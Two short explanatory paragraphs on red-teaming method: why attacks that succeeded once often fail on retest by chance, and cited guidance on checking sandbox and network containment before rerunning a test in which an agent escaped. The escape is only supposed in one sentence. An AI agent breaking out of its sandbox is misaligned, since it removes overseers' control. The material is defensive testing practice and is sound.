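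The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends keeping a regression set, a collection of tests to repeat after changes, and retesting unacceptable failures until the developer has resolved them. If the set consists of attacks that succeeded on their only attempt, and each actually works 30% of the time, about 70% of them will fail on the next attempt even if nobody has fixed anything. Running the attacks on both the old and new versions helps the team avoid mistaking this drop for an improvement.

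New voluntary US guidance recommends confirming that containment works before agents resume after an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. If an agent escapes during a red-team test, that means testing the sandbox and its network limits before repeating the scenario that led to the escape.
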